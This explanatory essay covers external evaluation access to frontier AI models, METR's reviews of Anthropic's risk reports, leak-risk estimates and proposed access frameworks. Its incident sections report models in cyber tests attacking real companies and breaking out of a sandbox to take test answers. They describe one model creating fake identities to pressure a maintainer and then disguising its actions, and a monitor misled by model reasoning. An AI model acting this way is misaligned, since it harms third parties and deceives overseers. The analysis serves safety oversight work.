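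Critics are more divided than the headlines suggest. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, called METR's scope extremely narrow, but he also considers the projects reasonable collaborations that could lead to better ones. The projects are a clear improvement on what came before. Apollo will have four months, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, spread over three visits. Those investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

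### Is there a Google counterpart?

Google doesn't appear to have announced embedded evaluators. It signed the White House accord, in which companies agreed to independent evaluations, but independent evaluators don't have to work inside the company.

The closest example so far is Google's participation in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Google, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, let METR test its most capable internal models, see their chain of thought and review non-public information about how the company used them. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but had no editorial control over that report.

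This access was substantial, but METR published one report covering several companies and didn't have the continuing access to Google's systems that its staff now have at Anthropic. Outsiders therefore have no recurring, public check on how Google uses its unreleased models, and Google's framework doesn't provide one.

### What METR's reviews have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of what deeper access can add. METR's *Updates* lists reviews going back to October 2025. METR did all the published ones on terms agreed before the embedded arrangement began, so they are evidence about earlier, more limited access.

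The first review of 2026 covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other materials, and judged in March that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

The review that followed in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Its main objections were to an employee survey about how people used the model:

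- The sample was small and the questions too coarse, so the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.
- The way Anthropic framed the survey could have influenced the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated responses to such questions.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also found a flaw in Anthropic's argument, which covered the danger of AI fully automating research but not the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. A company could pass a test meant to rule out full automation while its pace of development doubled, which is close to what METR reported six months later.

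METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic's conclusion was apparently right, but its published argument was poor, and only someone who examined that argument closely would have noticed. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to account for them.

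METR's May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* specifies that its claims don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic already had that model, which was considerably stronger than the one under review. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reprints, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and didn't make them generally available until June. So a reader in May could learn that Opus 4.6 was safe with respect to automated R&D, but could learn nothing about the most capable model Anthropic was using.

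Anthropic's August report partly corrected this. It covers unreleased models, and its chapter on misaligned AI is mainly about Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that chapter in October, working only from the internal report. They could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning about a model that outsiders had never used, but could not check that reasoning against the model's records.

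### The November assessment

METR had much deeper access for its November study of automated research, which took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to a summary reproduced by thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for internal models, computing power used in training, records of improvements in algorithms, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a set range of topics that excluded the most sensitive. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best met often with the evaluators. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

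METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main numerical evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI, though with significant uncertainty.

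METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration within a year, and found no significant ones. It cautioned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This weakens the finding but supports giving evaluators deep access, since one who had stopped after the first batch of data would have published a different answer.

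The private data also showed that a public report can mislead without stating anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said the acceleration was still below the doubling that marks Anthropic's threshold. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as ETV Bharat reports.

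METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. As a safeguard, METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

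Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying the details could help other developers speed up. That reason covers much more than the categories in the embedded terms, which are customer data, privileged documents and model architecture. If Anthropic applies these new categories strictly, METR should be able to publish more of its next assessment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, has called the November work separate from the embedded programme, so the new terms have not yet been tested on a case this difficult.

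### Can the companies end these arrangements?

Neither company's framework provides for embedded evaluators, including in section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's rule for development at the Critical threshold. Either company could therefore end its arrangement with embedded evaluators without breaking or amending its framework, although its contract with them may bind it for a while.

The arrangements aren't tied to capability thresholds either. Because METR's place at Anthropic doesn't depend on a model crossing one, its evaluators can start work before the company reaches a conclusion about its own model, but nothing obliges Anthropic to widen their access when a model becomes more dangerous. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR's first assessment, and could withhold the next run even if that run produced another Critical model.

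The White House accord adds some political pressure, but it is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. Legal compliance documents may not help much. Nathan Calvin alleges that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Thezvi reports that Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

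Flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows which kind of access works best, and writing METR's current terms into the policy now might lock in the wrong details. But Anthropic could still make a simpler commitment, such as always having at least one evaluator with third-tier access while it uses a model above its automated-research threshold. OpenAI could promise that its assessments will continue for as long as it develops models at Critical.

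Governments could also act without the companies' consent. After METR's November report, thezvi backed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argued that legislators should want to see the unredacted version.

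## What has gone wrong when outsiders tested dangerous models?

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, while outside testers were measuring the models' hacking ability. According to the developers' disclosures, these incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that AI companies hire to test models before release, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both had permission to run the tests.

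Outside access added only one of the incidents' several causes, a test environment connected to the internet. Irregular left its connection open by mistake, and AISI opened one on purpose. The testers had also switched off some safeguards that would have hidden what the models could do, but developers do the same in their own tests. The models took harmful steps that nobody had asked for, and their behavior depends largely on how the developers trained them.

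### Claude at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular built. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

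In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web domain. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke into it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

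The models ran without their usual classifiers and monitoring, though they still had their safety training. Anthropic later tested the classifiers used with its public Fable 5 model against these transcripts and found they would have blocked all three attacks.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Its researchers had rerun the transcripts from chosen points while changing the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked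 much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results may not predict what they would do to a real target.

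The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which also took place in an environment built by the same partner. An early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from its own tests and training, and found nothing else as severe.

This is the best evidence that the weak point was the handover to an outside firm. The search may have missed something, since Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged, though the search did find the four known incidents again. A separate Anthropic monitor failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

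### Other developers' models at Irregular

OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar incidents at the same firm. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website with the same domain as a fictional target. The model had also found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident a few days later.

Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

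In May, Google's Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as a fictional target, and used credentials it found in public repositories to enter two other companies' systems. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after a newspaper reported it (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). The test environment already had internet access, so Gemini did not break out of it.

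Google said it did not need to announce the incident because Gemini stopped itself each time and its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a generous reading, since Gemini had already entered three companies' protected systems before it stopped. Anthropic's reruns also call for caution, because a model that stops once may carry on if researchers repeat the run. Google also said Gemini believed the websites were part of the test, a kind of claim that Anthropic has since regretted making about Claude.

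In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says its engineers had checked that the fictional company's name didn't belong to a real one, but missed a little-known domain. It estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This made them hard to spot among logs full of legitimate attacks on simulated targets.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular hasn't published a total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He has a point, because the number of organisations attacked matters to them even if one open connection explains every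 attack.

The incidents also show a drawback of sharing testers. Four competing developers used the same firm, so its mistake exposed outsiders to all their models. Using more testers would limit the effect of any one mistake, but developers would have more environments to check.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's case is a better test of the models' conduct because AISI ran several models in the same set-up. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, of an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

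In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

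The figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35, while the five other models did so in none of 44. All seven models had internet access and no classifiers, so the difference probably lies in the models. It could reflect greater ability as much as worse behaviour, because a weaker model might fail at such an attack even if it tried. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

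AISI accepts some of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, which probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had named the networks in scope but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

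AISI was much faster than the companies to notice and report the problem. Its security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published its findings a week later. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July had gone undetected for about three months. The office of US Rep. Casar complained to Anthropic that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught those three. Anthropic's own search had also missed the January incident, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review.

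### The Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, without outside testers. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking and meant to isolate the test environment except for a route for installing software. According to SecurityBrief, the models linked vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research systems and at Hugging Face until they reached a database containing the test's solutions.

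| | Claude at Irregular | AISI's runs | OpenAI's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Classifiers and monitoring off | Cyber classifiers off | Cyber safeguards off |
| Internet | Open by mistake | Open by choice | Restricted; the models got out through an unknown flaw |
| Models' conduct | Attacked real systems despite signs that they were real | Deceived real people to solve the task | Broke out and stole the answers |
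| Added by outside access | A network that neither company had checked properly | AISI's decision to allow internet access | Nothing |

If OpenAI had banned every outside tester, the attack would still have happened. It was also harder to prevent than the incidents at Irregular, where somebody only had to check the connection. When a model can break out of a sealed environment, how well the environment is built and how closely it is monitored matter more than whether it belongs to the developer or a tester.

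### The halt and its cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Internal ones resumed after a brief pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that external ones had resumed too, so the external halt lasted at most 39 days. Before restarting, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

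- Isolation: run tests in a hardened environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Checks beforehand: have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable.
- Scope: tell the model which targets and actions are permitted, and phrase limits as instructions.
- Monitoring: watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

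The advice on phrasing follows from the incidents. Irregular told Claude in its tests that the model had no internet access. When this proved false, Claude could treat whatever it found online as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet would still apply if somebody had misconfigured the network.

These practices seem well chosen. Checking the connection would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and a solvable task might have prevented some of those at AISI. Partners that need internet access for a test can still ask for it, and Anthropic will consider whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Anthropic's later assessment says partners "must meet" these practices. A government institute or a security firm can probably meet them, but a small university group might struggle to provide continuous monitoring and a person ready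 to respond to alerts. The practices don't apply to customers who use models with the safeguards on.

Anthropic didn't say how many tests it cancelled or postponed, so outsiders can't measure how much the halt disrupted testing. The halt was long for this kind of work, since Irregular usually completes a round of testing in 48 to 72 hours. A delayed test is also much less useful once the model is on sale. The halt covered cyber evaluations, so it may not have affected outside testing for biological risks. Irregular also disabled the affected test, and AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models.

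Tighter rules can also have the lasting drawback of making tests less realistic. Irregular argues that removing internet access can do this, because real attackers use the internet. An evaluator who keeps a model in a sealed environment may therefore underestimate how much it could help a criminal. AISI is trying to preserve realism by building finer network controls, and now requires its teams to justify internet access each time. OpenAI, which had paused some internal work on Astra over similar worries, also promised to review how it approves outside tests with internet access or reduced safeguards.

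### Leaked weights and unauthorised use

The disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI report no case of weights leaking through an outside researcher, or of someone using a partner's access to a restricted model without permission. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the disclosures are about what models did during tests.

One lapse involved outside contractors who weren't testing the models' dangerous abilities. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had permission to use the models, so this was a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, not unauthorised access.

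The incidents are strong evidence that a trustworthy tester isn't enough, because a model can do damage even when its user follows the rules, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 and AISI's rate of 1 in 12 come from different tasks and models, and AISI had opened the internet connection for every run. No company has published comparable rates for its internal and external tests, which could show whether outsiders run tests less safely.

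All the incidents also happened in hacking tests, where the tester tells the model to attack something. Researchers who study a model's activations or ask it about virology don't give it that instruction, and they may not need to let it run programs. Their access carries different risks, chiefly that a person misuses or leaks what they learn, and the summer's incidents can't be used to estimate those risks.

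## Should outside access shrink as models become more dangerous?

The case for letting fewer outsiders hold copies of a dangerous model's weights is strong, but the case for restricting access to models on the developer's own servers is much weaker. For the strongest models, there are good reasons to deepen that access.

### The case for fewer holders

Once someone has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't recall it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that whoever holds the copy can also remove the model's refusals cheaply, citing an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power.

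Models have leaked after companies shared them with approved outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and government organisations, and somebody leaked it to the forum 4chan, where anyone could download it (Fortune, 2023). Two US senators complained that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the full model was online within days (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). About a year later, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models, VentureBeat reported. That copy had a watermark, which may help trace a leak but can't reverse it.

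RAND (2024) cites these two cases as evidence that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and authorise fewer people to access them.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners that hold a copy. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in any year, independently of the others. The 1% is illustrative, because two public cases are too few to give a real rate. With five partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). With fifty, it is 39.5%. The risk also builds up over time, so five partners would have a 14% chance of at least one leak within three years.

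### How far the sum holds

The calculation applies to partners who hold copies of the weights, and none of the three frameworks provides for giving copies to outside researchers. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A partner can lose a password or let the wrong person use an account, but the developer can cut off the intruder.

However, the developer has to notice the intruder first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still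 had access when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later. Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The outcome was much better than a leak of weights, because Anthropic still controlled the model. But David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a breach had been nearly inevitable. Anthropic had admitted only 40 companies, but thousands of their employees probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that doesn't follow from the breach, which shows that unauthorized access was possible but not who else had it.

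Hosted access can also leak information about a model's reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process that let researchers move reasoning traces between models. This could make it cheaper to train a rival model on a stronger model's output, a process called distillation. Unlike a stolen copy of the model, which works immediately, distillation still takes effort and computing power.

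The independence assumption also matters because partners may use the same software or contractor, so one flaw could expose several at once. If each partner's chance of leaking stays at 1%, shared causes make it less likely that at least one partner leaks, because leaks tend to happen together. The third row of the table assumes that half of each partner's risk comes from a single cause that would expose every partner.

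| Assumption (illustrative) | At least one leak in a year, 5 partners | At least one leak in a year, 50 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% each after vetting and controls, independent | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% each, half of it from a shared cause | 3.0% | 22.6% |
| 1% each, all leak together or not at all | 1% | 1% |

The Mythos case shows a different kind of link, in which the breach at Mercor gave away information that made a break-in elsewhere easier. If every partner knows something about a developer's habits, each new one could slightly raise the chance of a leak through the others, and the 1% would grow with the number of partners.

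Vetting and controls lower the risk from each partner. If they cut each partner's chance of a leak to a tenth, fifty partners would be about as risky as five unvetted ones. But vetting usually assesses an organisation, and the Mistral leak came from one employee of a chosen customer, so it would make more sense to count people than partners. By that count, a research team of six adds little to the thousands who could already use Mythos, and a developer that wanted far fewer people to have access would have to start with its customers. Researchers may be riskier per person, though, because some need a helpful-only version of the model, which would be more useful to a thief.

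### Does misuse take many users?

In May 2025 Anthropic argued similarly that the few of its own employees who could steal a model added little to the weapons risk, because that risk came from large numbers of users. By the same logic, a few vetted researchers using a helpful-only model on Anthropic's servers should add very little risk. The argument doesn't apply to researchers who have their own copies of the model, because any one of them could post the weights online.

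Whether a small number of users is reassuring also depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training. Most of them would probably fail even with a model's help, so the danger depends heavily on how many try. The higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns a single well-resourced team. Having few users is much less reassuring there, because one team is enough to cause the harm.

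The argument is also less reassuring for cyberattacks. One person can run a model against many targets at once and retry after each failure, so a single user with an unguarded model can do the work of many people. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber row in its table of thresholds, so there is no stated threat model to check the argument against.

Vetted researchers are still unlikely to attack anyone on purpose. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how the models caused the harm in the 2026 hacking tests, including one that OpenAI ran itself.

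In 2025, Anthropic gave less weight to insider threats at the automated research threshold because it feared sabotage by an AI system more than theft. On that view, an outsider who looks for signs of sabotage lowers the risk. Its current recommendations for this threshold also cover theft and malicious employees, so its earlier reasoning no longer supports generous outside access.

Another problem is that outsiders can learn how a company improves its models without accessing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques and know-how behind better models, some of which can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights and proposes five security levels, most of which rely on keeping teams and their knowledge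 apart. The highest levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

These restrictions would hinder an embedded evaluator, who learns most by talking to staff and reading internal records. An evaluator who only sends questions to a hosted model learns far less about how the company trained it, but can't tell from the answers alone whether AI is speeding up the company's research, which is why METR needed private figures. At this threshold, the riskiest access is also the most useful, which is a reason to limit how many people get it but not to end it.

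### The case for deeper access

The main argument for giving outsiders more access as models become more dangerous is that a missed danger matters more in a strong model than in a weak one, which can't do much harm anyway. Missing a danger in a strong model could lead a company to release it without enough safeguards or to trust it with internal work it might sabotage.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, with deeper access for larger jumps in capability. They suggest AL1, the shallowest, for minor updates or models with low systemic risk. AL2 would suit models with significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit models with "step-changes in capabilities" or releases that depend on the outside results. They think AL2 is clearly within reach for companies today and is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

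Their reasoning is about false negatives, dangerous abilities that a test misses. An evaluator who can only send prompts can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a dangerous behaviour appears only after an unusual prompt, thousands of ordinary ones may never trigger it. An evaluator with white-box access can alter the model's internal state directly, and studies of open-weight models have found harmful behaviours this way that prompting missed. More access and time can also reduce false positives, in which evaluators think a model is more dangerous than it is, because they can rerun tests and understand the context better. Companies could therefore benefit too.

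Open models may be easier to break than closed ones, so deeper access could reveal less in a model with better safety training. But the argument about unusual prompts applies to any model too large to test exhaustively.

The second argument is that a developer has a motive to read ambiguous evidence favourably, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold can mean delays, expensive security and fewer customers. The problems that METR found in Anthropic's risk reports in May and November both made the company's position look better than the evidence did, though this doesn't prove bad faith. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger protections as a precaution.

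Outside evaluators have less to lose than the developer from unfavorable results, and Charnock and colleagues add that involving them makes it harder for the developer to publish only its best results. These benefits shrink if the company can choose the evaluators, pay them and decide whether to invite them back.

Neither argument implies that a company should admit everyone who might find something. Suppose its own tests leave a 4% chance that a model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, and each outside team finds half of whatever the earlier ones missed. The first team lowers that chance by two percentage points, the second by one and the third by half a point. If each team held a copy of the weights and had a 1% chance of leaking it, the second team would add about as much risk as it removed, and the third would add more. If the chance of a leak were 0.1% per team, even the fifth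 team would remove more risk than it added.

These numbers, like those for leaks, are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a leak and a missed danger are equally harmful. A leak from hosted access is usually less harmful than a leak of the weights, so hosted access would justify more teams. The assumption that each team finds half of the remaining dangers is also too optimistic for teams that think alike. A sixth team running the same tests as the first five might find nothing, while one with an unusual method might find what they missed.

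### Fewer people with deeper access

A company can reduce the number of people who could leak a model without reducing the number of researchers with enough access to find what it missed. In one list of urgent measures, RAND advises companies both to authorise fewer people to access the weights and to bring in advanced outside red-teamers who simulate realistic attackers. It notes that most work with a model doesn't require reading all the weights, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

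Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards this middle position with their embedded evaluators, but neither has offered comparable access to researchers at large.

This compromise is hardest on independent academics. A company that can admit only a few people will choose evaluators with a track record, secure offices and lawyers. METR has all of these because it already works with the companies. A university group without previous access would struggle to build the record it needs to get in. Other scientists also could not repeat a study that only six people were able to run.

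A small group also misses problems that nobody planned to look for. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to show that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They didn't have to persuade the company that the question was worth studying. If only a few appointed teams with agreed tasks could have fine-tuned the model, somebody might still have found the problem, but perhaps much later.

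Shared mistakes are another drawback, as the incidents at Irregular showed. Evaluators who move between companies could spread blind spots in the same way, by using the same tests and the same idea of what counts as dangerous at each one.

A company could reduce these drawbacks by letting its appointed evaluators run some experiments designed by others. An academic would submit a test, and the evaluators would run it on the restricted model and publish the result. The academic would not need to see the weights or the company's records. This wouldn't fully replace open access, because research often changes direction after the first result and the evaluators would have to approve every follow-up. But it would allow outsiders to test some questions that neither the company nor its evaluators had thought of.

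### Kembery and Reed's rules for access decisions

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that companies make access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. They think both kinds of error are costly. Too much access can let users bypass safeguards and spread models that nobody can recall. Too little can delay safety research, leave valuable uses undeveloped and concentrate decisions about AI in fewer hands. They propose that companies add a "Responsible Access Policy" to their safety frameworks, which would work in four steps:

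1. The company tests what the model can do under each style of access, since a model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe once customers can fine-tune it.
2. It assesses each group of users, including their aims, skills, time and resources.
3. It commits in advance to the strength of evidence that would lead it to grant or withdraw a style of access, and publishes a summary.
4. It reviews its decisions as models and uses change.

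The company would record the results in an "Access Assessment Matrix". The rows are four user groups: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are four styles of access: a chat interface, an API, a fine-tuning API and downloadable weights. Each cell shows whether there is strong evidence that the access would be safe and beneficial, the company needs more research, or the evidence suggests that the risks might outweigh the benefits.

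The cell for the research community and the fine-tuning API matters most to the university team that wanted to test whether fine-tuning weakens refusals. If it was marked as needing more research, the team could ask what evidence was missing. Kembery and Reed suggest trying out uncertain cases through a secure, closely monitored API for a sustained period. They also want a report on each decision to state what would have to change for the company to reverse it. The three current frameworks don't give rejected researchers that information.

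The proposal's main weakness is that the company still makes every decision. Kembery and Reed acknowledge that a company may prefer the access that attracts the most paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users. A published rule would make a bad decision easier to criticise, but the proposal doesn't provide for appeals or penalties. Kembery and Reed also warn that if companies implement the policy poorly, it could weaken support for legislation without making access any safer.

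The matrix would also need more detail for models above a threshold. Its "research community" category covers both national laboratories and individual doctoral students. The columns don't include hosted access to activations and gradients, although the paper elsewhere mentions weights inspection as a possible style of access. Companies would have to estimate what different attackers could do over different periods, which Kembery and Reed expect to be a significant challenge.

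Kembery and Reed found Anthropic's then-new access controls encouraging, and thought no other frontier framework at the time had a procedure for deciding who could use a model and how. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to set criteria for trusted users, which moves its policy away from their proposal.

### Toh and Jain's access tiers

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, want to take decisions about access away from developers. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) sorts AI systems into three tiers and restricts access more tightly for riskier systems.

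- Tier 1, for learning, covers deliberately limited systems that anyone can use anonymously, often with open weights.
- Tier 2, for exploration, covers substantial capability below the frontier. Users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as capability rises.
- Tier 3, for the frontier, is available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. The developer logs all use and can revoke access, and the weights are not publicly downloadable.

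A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. Its overall tier is the highest of the four, so a company couldn't put a frontier model in Tier 1 by selling it as a classroom tutor. Autonomy runs on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its other abilities are more modest.

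Toh and Jain express access as a number from 0, for none, to 1, for anonymous downloads. The maximum access allowed falls as capability, autonomy or potential consequences rise, and can increase with demonstrated safety. It reaches zero at a separate ceiling, above which nobody should build or deploy the system.

An independent body such as a national AI safety institute would assign the tiers based on published evaluations and the developer's evidence. A standards organisation would publish common international criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The plan requires structured access for auditors and red-teamers in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

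The plan's main weakness is that no institution currently has the authority to run it. Even Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements. Toh and Jain accept that their plan depends on such institutions, on a young science of evaluation and on cooperation between countries. They also concede that it would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish frontier weights anyway.

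Using a single number for access is also a problem, because it combines how many people have access with how much each person can do. One number can't describe both six evaluators who can see a model's activations and a million customers who can only chat with it. The middle position depends on giving fewer people deeper access. Toh and Jain's separate class for auditors allows this, but their formula doesn't represent it.

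It is also unclear where independent academics would fit. The paper lists safety and alignment research among the purposes of Tier 2, whose systems are below the frontier. Its examples for Tier 3 are defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure. Vetted researchers could still enter Tier 3, but an institute would have to decide whether an academic whose research might be unwelcome qualified. That might be fairer than leaving the decision to the company whose model the academic wants to test.

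### Where the sides part

Few people on either side of the debate over wider access want to give outsiders downloadable copies of the most dangerous models. Critics of the companies mostly ask for deeper access to models that stay on the companies' own systems. The remaining disagreements are largely about facts that the companies could help establish.

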